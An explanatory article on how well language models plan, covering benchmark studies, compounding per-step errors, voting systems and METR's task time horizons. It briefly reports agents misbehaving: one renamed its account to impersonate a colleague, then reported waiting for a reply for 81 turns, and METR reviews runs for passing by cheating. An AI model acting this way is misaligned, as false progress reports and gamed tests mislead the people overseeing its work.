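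When a planning puzzle is written in ordinary language, its answer key can depend on one interpretation of the wording. On a trip-planning test from Google, GPT-5.4 scored 5% and Gemini-3-flash 98%. La Malfa and colleagues examined the low scores and found that the key counts a day of travel as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had counted it only for the city of departure, which is a reasonable reading. A 5% score on such a test may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model plans.

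### Eight harder domains

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp avoided these problems in the updated version of their study, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the answers. The tasks are much bigger than PlanBench's. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems never need more than 16 steps, while some of the new ones have hundreds of blocks (up to 477) and plans of over 1,000 steps.

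Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools. The validator VAL checked every plan. For comparison, three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Two of them had won their sections of the 2023 competition.

GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, and the older LAMA solved 204. The table shows the two strongest model families' scores in each domain, alongside their scores on the obfuscated versions.

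| Domain (45 tasks each) | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern with robots | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic: carry passengers in a lift | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 | 45 |
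| Rovers: collect samples and images on a planet | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to marked squares | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| **Total (360)** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** | **234** |

Gemini's lead over the planner Scorpion Maidu comes entirely from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 tasks to the planner's 53. The planner led in the other six domains combined, 181 to 156. Corrêa and colleagues point out that models do particularly well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as it does in Childsnack and Spanner. In Rovers, where several vehicles must divide many small jobs among themselves, Gemini solved about half as many tasks as the planner.

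A difference of 11 tasks in 360 is also small when each model gets one attempt. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with their real names and 39 with random ones, although renaming shouldn't make a task easier. The total supports the claim that the best models rival good planners on these tasks, but it isn't strong evidence that they are better.

Several of the valid plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for the lift. A long plan isn't necessarily hard to find, though. A lift that carries its passengers one at a time needs four actions for each: go to the passenger's floor, let them in, go to their destination, let them out. The largest lift task has 470 passengers, so this routine would give a plan of up to 1,880 steps without any search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used a similar routine that begins by putting every block on the table. Writing such plans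 still requires keeping an accurate record of the situation over hundreds of steps. Earlier models couldn't keep one for even a short plan.

The language models need far more computing resources than the planners to get these results. The planners run on a single processor core and typically finish a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model that solved 157 of the tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners.

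### What the models do with disguised tasks

Replacing every name with a random string lowered all the models' scores, but the stronger models' scores fell less. GPT-4.1 went from solving 20 tasks to solving none. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of the tasks it had solved, GPT-5 lost 26%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%, which left it with 231 solved tasks, three fewer than Scorpion Maidu.

A model may still recognise a puzzle after its terms have been disguised. Google's models show some of their reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the puzzle from its structure alone. For example, a grid on which one object pushes another is probably Sokoban, whatever the objects are called. The model consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In the first four domains, it could have drawn on familiar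 solutions from its training data.

The scores suggest that this didn't matter much. Gemini went from 104 solved tasks to 97 in the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. If its success on disguised tasks had depended on recognising the originals, its score should have fallen far more in the second group.

The model did use many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar increase in QwQ-32B, a smaller open reasoning model, which typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem and far fewer for an ordinary one. Reasoning models seem able to make up for the lack of meaningful names by writing more, until they reach their token limit.

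### One model with and without reasoning

GPT-4.1 scored 20 on the standard tasks, and GPT-5 scored 205. Corrêa and colleagues say the increase is likely due to GPT-5's training on problems that need reasoning, though they didn't isolate the effect of that training. A more direct test is to run the same model with and without reasoning.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ACPBench Hard, a test with 1,040 open-ended questions about planning problems in 13 domains. The questions cover, for example, which actions are possible now, what an action would change, and which step of a plan fails first. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, answered 47.8% of a set of 800 questions correctly with its thinking mode off and 62.0% with it on.

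The two conditions differed in more than whether the model wrote out its reasoning. The worked examples in the prompt showed full reasoning in one condition and only answers in the other, and the settings for choosing tokens at random differed too. We also can't learn much about the effect of training from this comparison, because a model trained to reason keeps what it learned even with its thinking switched off. The 14 points measure what written reasoning adds to an already trained model.

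Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues report nearly the reverse case. They asked four models without reasoning training, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, for complete plans in five domains. Two of the domains were new, assigning traffic to servers and finding suitable beds for hospital patients. In one condition the model gave its plan straight away, and in another it first wrote out its thoughts in response to "let's think step by step".

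| Model | Plan straight away | Written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 62.5% |

Each percentage covers just 40 tasks, and none of the differences remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Still, three of the four models improved by 15 to 20 points, and the exception is one of the two weakest. So written reasoning probably helps even a model with no special training in it.

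Both experiments support the claim that reasoning improves planning. Neither shows close to a tenfold increase, but they used smaller or older models and mostly shorter problems. It is unknown how much of GPT-5's improvement came from reasoning rather than from other changes.

### Corridors and sliding tiles

In *SokoBench*, published in January 2026, Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on a minimal version of Sokoban. The warehouse is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box in between, so the solution is the same move repeated the right number of times. The models did well in short corridors, became unreliable beyond about 25 to 30 moves, and failed almost completely in the longest corridors, which had 100 squares.

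It seems strange that reasoning models should fail here when GPT-5 could write 1,729 correct steps for a lift. The explanation that Monti and colleagues favour is counting. The corridor appears in the prompt as a row of identical characters, and the model has to know exactly how many there are, because one move too many or too few makes the answer wrong. In a PDDL file every floor and passenger has its own name, so the model can follow the names. The models also often fell into repeating the same thought until they hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. (Researchers have argued along similar lines about the Tower of Hanoi, another puzzle with long and simple solutions.)

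The 25-move limit doesn't apply to all reasoning models. La Malfa and colleagues tested other models on the longest corridors, which were 90 to 100 squares long. GPT-5 solved 34% of them, Gemini-2.5-flash 78% and Gemini-3-flash 76%. From the original results, they calculated a rate of about 13% for GPT-5-mini.

The 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame, involves much less counting and much more search. It has only 181,440 solvable positions, none needing more than 31 moves, so a simple search program can solve any of them almost immediately. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 positions in November 2025 and didn't let them run code.

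Given only the rules, GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the tile puzzles. With three worked examples of a search procedure in the prompt, it solved 30%, the highest first-attempt score of any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at best one puzzle out of 50, and the small Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Most of these two models' failures came from illegal moves, which means they had failed to track where the tiles were.

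The researchers then gave each model up to three more attempts at the puzzles it had failed, starting from the last legal position. When they also told GPT-5-Thinking what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution had, its total success rate rose to 68%. Each success took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average.

In the last part of the experiment, the models no longer had to keep track of the board. At every turn they saw the current position, a list of the legal moves and the move they had just made, and had to choose the next move. No model solved any of the puzzles, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run.

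Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence that the models are poor at planning even when they don't have to keep track of the tiles themselves. The set-up may be partly responsible. Each turn was a new request, so the model had no record of its earlier plan or of positions more than one move back. A person with so little record of the puzzle might also keep returning to the same positions.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect in models that had a record of everything they had done so far. GPT-4o solved at most 77.5% of the tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but at most 40% when it acted one step at a time. Acting should have been no harder, because the model could write a complete plan first and then carry it out. It could also check the current state at any time. Across the four models, only 7% of actions followed such a check, and most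 failed runs ended with an action that was impossible at that point.

### Finding one way and ruling out every way

Some questions about planning are harder than finding a plan. For example, a model can plan a package delivery by finding one route that works, but it has to rule out every route to say that the delivery is impossible.

ACPBench Hard includes questions of this second kind. In one, the model must name an action that can never become possible. In a logistics problem that Huang and colleagues describe, the right answer was unloading the aeroplane at a place with no airport. The model answered with a flight between two airports, which was possible from the start. It correctly stated that a flight needs an airport at both ends, but it inferred which places were airports from where the plane was.

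Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B, with thinking turned on, scored 93% at finding the first faulty step in a plan and 76% at working out what an action changes, but 7% on questions about actions that can never happen. Across the eleven open models they tested, none with more than 27 billion parameters, larger size and written reasoning improved answers about single steps but did almost nothing for answers about everything that could ever happen.

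Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't list all the possibilities. To test this, they put a complete and correct list in the prompt. On questions about which facts can ever become true, Qwen's score rose from 57% to 70%, as expected. But on questions about actions that can never happen, the score rose only from 7% to 10%, so something besides the missing list must be making those questions hard.

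This weakness matters in practice because people sometimes ask for things that can't be done. According to Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, o1-preview recognised only 27% of the unsolvable Blocksworld problems in a 2024 test. In their own tests, they made some tasks impossible, for example by removing the only truck in the city where a package had to arrive. The models identified the task as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, and in the rest they nearly always produced a plan or took an action.

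Except for the 2024 o1-preview result, these numbers come from small models or models without reasoning training, so the leading systems may do much better. Corrêa and colleagues measured only whether a model could find a valid plan, so their high scores don't show whether this is true.

### Shortest plans

Bohnet and colleagues, the Google DeepMind group that found optimal plans in Gemini 3 Pro's answers to large Blocksworld problems, built their problems so that they could calculate the shortest plan by formula. In the main sets, no tower contains more than one of the goal blocks, the blocks that have to end up in the new tower. Every block on top of a goal block has to go to the table, which takes two actions, unstacking it and putting it down. Placing each goal block on the previous one takes two more. The length of the shortest plan is therefore

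C = 2 × (the number of blocks lying on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (the number of goal blocks − 1).

In one example with 50 blocks, the goal is to put block 3 on top of block 16. Seven blocks are stacked on block 3 and three on block 16. All ten have to be moved out of the way first, at two steps each, and moving block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 steps.

The group then raised the number of goal blocks from 4 to 220. Gemini 3 Pro found a valid plan for about 58% of these problems, and some of its plans were the shortest possible even with more than 100 goal blocks. But it found a shortest plan for only 21% of the problems, so well over half of its valid plans were longer than necessary. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that the models track the optimum with "near-perfect precision".

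Putting two goal blocks in each tower made the order of moves matter more. The model still found valid plans about 58% of the time, but it found a shortest plan for only 10% of the problems, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. It appears to use a good routine for separate towers and a wasteful one when the towers interfere with each other.

On the problems it solved, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, regardless of problem size, as one would expect if it was working through the moves one at a time.

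Bohnet and colleagues also report that Gemini solved problems well beyond the size at which the classical planners failed. LAMA stopped finding plans at about 25 goal blocks, and a search program that guarantees shortest plans solved no problems. But these programs had a limit of 60 seconds, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, who think planners still have a decisive advantage in finding shortest plans. A planner that guarantees shortest plans also proves that its answer is the shortest, which a language model does not do. Here only the formula showed which plans were optimal.

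### Adding a checker or a planner

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model generates a plan and a separate program checks it. If the plan fails, the program returns the errors and the model tries again. A plan that passes is valid even if the model is unreliable.

A validator is well suited to catching the errors models typically make. In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 89% of the failed plans contained an action that was impossible when its turn came, which a validator always detects. A second language model is a poor substitute. When the same researchers used a separate call to the same model to review each action before it was taken, success didn't improve for any of the four models. Kambhampati's group had earlier found that models made their plans worse by criticising them, although *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic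 Self-Critique* later argued the opposite. Monti and colleagues note that o1-preview's success at Sokoban rose from about 10–12% to 43% with LLM-Modulo.

In NL2Plan, by contrast, the model only writes the PDDL, and a classical planner does the search. La Malfa and colleagues built a similar system in which the model also repairs its PDDL when the planner or validator reports a problem. With this system, GPT-5.4 scored 90% on one of the four PlanBench sets and 100% on the other three, compared with 7–49% across the four sets by itself.

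The same system made no difference for Gemini-3-flash, which scored 97–99% both alone and with the planner. In the long Sokoban corridors, the system helped GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 but hurt both Gemini models.

| Corridors of 90–100 squares | Model alone | With a planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | about 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 40% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 76% | 68% |

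A planner can make results worse because it solves whatever problem it receives. If the model miscounts the squares, the planner returns a correct plan for a corridor of the wrong length. Monti and colleagues also tried a planner with GPT-5-mini, and only 7 errors in 320 runs came from faulty PDDL syntax. In most of the other failures, the file was valid PDDL but described a different corridor. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem when they had Qwen3.5-27B write programs to list every reachable state. The final answer was right whenever the program's list was right, but the programs were wrong so often that the score on reachable facts fell from 57% to 35%.

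Recent scores refute the claim that language models can't plan at all, but their plans still need checking. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and the researchers needed the validator VAL to tell the invalid plans from the valid ones. Where a reliable formal description exists, running a validator takes very little compute, and a classical planner may well solve the whole problem in seconds.

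Most requests, like the one about the London office, come without such a description. If the model writes its own and omits the English Channel, the planner will route the truck across the sea, and the validator will accept the plan.

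## How errors at single steps limit the length of a plan

GPT-5's longest plan for the lift had 1,729 steps, and a single impossible step would have made the whole plan invalid. A model that gets 99% of steps right would almost never produce a valid plan that long. The length of the plans a model can produce depends on how often it makes mistakes and what happens after them.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each step of a plan succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the plan. A plan of n steps then works with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a plan of 10 steps works about 90% of the time, and a plan of 100 steps about 37%.

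To find the length at which the success rate has dropped to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms. This gives n ln p = ln s, so

n = ln s / ln p.

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, n is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Raising p to 0.999 increases n to about 693 steps.

| Success per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
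| 99% | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 513 |

When p is close to 1, the plan length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula and argue that tests with short questions hide this effect. On such a test, going from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by less than one point, but it lets the model complete plans ten times as long. To have an even chance of completing the 1,729 steps for the lift, a model must average no more than about one error in 2,500 steps.

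The table also shows that a plan that has to work 95% of the time can be only about one-thirteenth as long as one that has to work 50% of the time.

### Catching and repairing errors

So far every error has been final, but a driver who forgets the package can go back for it. Suppose the model, or a program that checks its work, catches and repairs a fraction r of the errors. A step then fails for good only if an error occurs and also slips through, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The effective success rate per step is

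p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999. An agent that makes a mistake every hundred steps but repairs nine out of ten gets as far as one that makes a mistake every thousand steps and repairs none. The formula overstates the benefit of repair, since it assumes that a repair takes no extra work, never goes wrong, and is still possible when somebody notices the error.

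Agents often have the information they need to fix an error but don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, which the model Claude read and annotated. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 runs, but no response removed it. The paper also describes a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

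These numbers don't give a value for r, because a sample of failed runs leaves out every run that an agent rescued. Some evidence suggests that r has risen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often, whereas an older one tended to repeat failed actions. But *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were still worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from outside.

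A harness can also help by letting an agent return to an earlier checkpoint and try another route, which raised success rates on long tasks in *AgentRewind* (2026). This works best when the error was a slip. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 others, they judged that the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

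### Where independence fails

Some tasks are harder than others, and using their average error rate makes the predicted success rate too low. Suppose half of all deliveries have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 1%. The average is 0.55%, from which the formula predicts that 6% of deliveries with 500 steps will succeed. In fact, about 31% would succeed, nearly all of them from the half with the lower error rate.

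In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This is the same idea as pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps. Ord has since concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that decline. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same success rates even if the risk within each task is constant, because the runs that last longest are mostly on easy tasks.

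Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. The task was a chain of small calculations, each of which multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to explain most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b. So a success rate measured on short tasks may be too optimistic for long ones.

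An early mistake can also spoil later steps directly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that keep a wrong assumption in their notes and build on it, such as by refining a plan based on a misdiagnosis. The result may be consistent but wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. It finds that long runs tend to either go well or fail badly.

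### Following a plan that is already there

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how well models carry out a plan, separately from whether they can make one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The sequence of words was the plan, so the model only had to work out the next sum.

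Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model tested, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. The errors came from having to do both while keeping the total up to date.

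Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. The researchers thought the growing conversation might be harder to process, or the model's earlier mistakes might be causing new ones. To separate these two effects, they rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, the largest models stayed nearly perfect. Their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the new sum was no harder. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It makes some sense because language models learn to predict how a text continues, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

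Training models to reason stopped self-conditioning, but making them larger didn't. Qwen3 models with thinking mode on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their past answers were right or wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The experiment also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have left them less to imitate. It doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but Gemma3 models that were only told to think step by step were still less accurate after wrong answers. Reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length, since length still affected both of Zhao's models, which also reasoned.

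Another test gave the model all the words at once and measured the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could add up no more than six words. When the leading models of 2025 wrote out their reasoning, the length they could handle varied greatly from model to model.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
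|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column comes from applying the formula backwards, so it assumes that errors are independent. On that assumption, the first and last models differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step, although one list is 18 times as long as the other.

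Sums are a forgiving test because a model can add the numbers in any order, but the test gives no credit for noticing an error and correcting it later. Real tasks also offer more than one correct route. The researchers examined annotated failures on three more realistic tests and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1. That is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

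*The Illusion of Thinking*, a controversial Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues from June 2025, centred on this puzzle. The accuracy of the reasoning models they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to zero. Past that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

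Compounding errors would make a model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi collapse suddenly as disks are added, even if its reasoning got no worse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right would solve the puzzle 86% of the time with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and less than 1% with ten.

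A constant error rate doesn't explain all the failures, however. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. As in Zhao's calculations, a longer task seems to have made the early steps harder.

The model Claude Opus wrote most of the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). One of its objections is that a model could fail because it ran out of space. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve disks but not thirteen. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before this limit, and suggests that models chose to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

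Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that left out the puzzles with more than twelve disks. They reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Neither a token limit nor a shortened answer explains an illegal move that early. They also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's token selection, and its performance still collapsed. That rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but a model can make errors at a steady rate without any randomness.

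Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was more damaging. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original study marked models as failing it. The revised version drops those cases and notes that models already did badly with three pairs, when the puzzle takes only 11 moves.

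Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty in this puzzle.

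The Tower of Hanoi gave the opposite result. The researchers asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is strong evidence that the output limit didn't cause the failures. It fits compounding errors, because splitting up the answer doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right. A smaller model in *BeyondBench* (2025) failed in a similar way. With seven disks, it made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one, but continued to move 63, where it wrote that it had finished.

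Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could have remembered the program, which is a textbook exercise, but the result still shows that a model can know the method and fail to write out the moves. Sinha and colleagues also attribute the failures in the Apple study to execution, which would explain why including the algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

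### A million steps without an error

Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model not trained to reason. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the model's chance of success on its own would have been about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

The MAKER system made a separate call to the model for every move. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned one move and the resulting position. No call included the rest of the history, so the model had no growing record of mistakes to imitate.

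The system then put each move to a vote. It kept asking for answers until one had k more votes than any other. If an answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all n moves right is p^n. Small differences in p therefore have a large effect on long plans. Over 1,000 moves, the chance of making no errors is about 37% when p is 0.999 and about 90% when p is 0.9999.

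| Winning margin k | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The researchers used a margin of three votes. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks wouldn't need many more votes per step.

Voting fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong both times. But a few moves in the full puzzle were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, the system threw out any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

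Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting barely helped on their sums. A likely reason is that their votes were all based on the same long history, including its mistakes, whereas MAKER's votes were based only on the current position.

MAKER shows that unreliable steps don't have to limit the length of a task, as long as the task divides into small steps and the model usually gets each one right. The researchers say they set out to test the execution of a plan, not insight. They put the strategy in the prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step, and every position had one correct next move.

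Making a plan often involves a choice that the model usually gets wrong. On the path-star graphs with five arms, trained models picked the right first node only a fifth of the time, which is no better than chance, and voting among random guesses does not improve on chance. Voting can even make things worse, because if most attempts send the truck down the closed road, the vote will select that road. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues have also begun to use voting to decide how to divide a task. Models proposed ways to break up large multiplications and then voted on the proposals. The results were promising, but multiplication is also a task with a known method.

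## How long a real task an agent can finish

The length of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle can be counted in moves, but nobody knows in advance how many steps it will take to find a fault in a large program, and two good programmers may approach it differently. Researchers therefore measure the length of a real task by the time a skilled person needs to finish it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of this kind in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) calls it the 50% time horizon and defines it as the time people typically take to finish tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

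### From timed experts to one number

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.
2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For tasks without a usable human time, METR relies on an estimate.
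3. Each agent attempts every task about six to eight times. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating.
4. A fitting program finds the curve that best predicts the agent's passes and failures from the lengths of the tasks.

The curve is a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and slopes down towards zero for very long ones. In a form equivalent to the one that METR published in March 2026, it is

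chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

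Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has an h of about 12 hours, and a β of 0.6 approximates its fitted curve. For a success rate of 80%, 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.099. The 80% horizon is therefore 12 × 0.099 ≈ 1.2 hours, or about 71 minutes. The last column below shows how much a steeper slope would change this.

| Required success rate | Longest task if β = 0.6 | Longest task if β = 1 |
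|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 3 hours |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

The bottom rows only show what the formula implies. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

If agents failed only through independent errors at single steps, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. The real drop is much larger because tasks of the same length differ so much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

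The horizon measures task difficulty, but people often mistake it for how long an agent can work by itself. When an agent completes a task that would take a person 12 hours, it typically finishes several times faster. An agent can also run for days without achieving anything, and one spent 81 turns waiting for a reply from the wrong colleague.

METR also doesn't count many small jobs as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

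### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, from 2019, could finish tasks that take a person about two seconds, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The leading models of late 2026 can finish tasks that take a person about a week.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | a few minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | about 1 hour |
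| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

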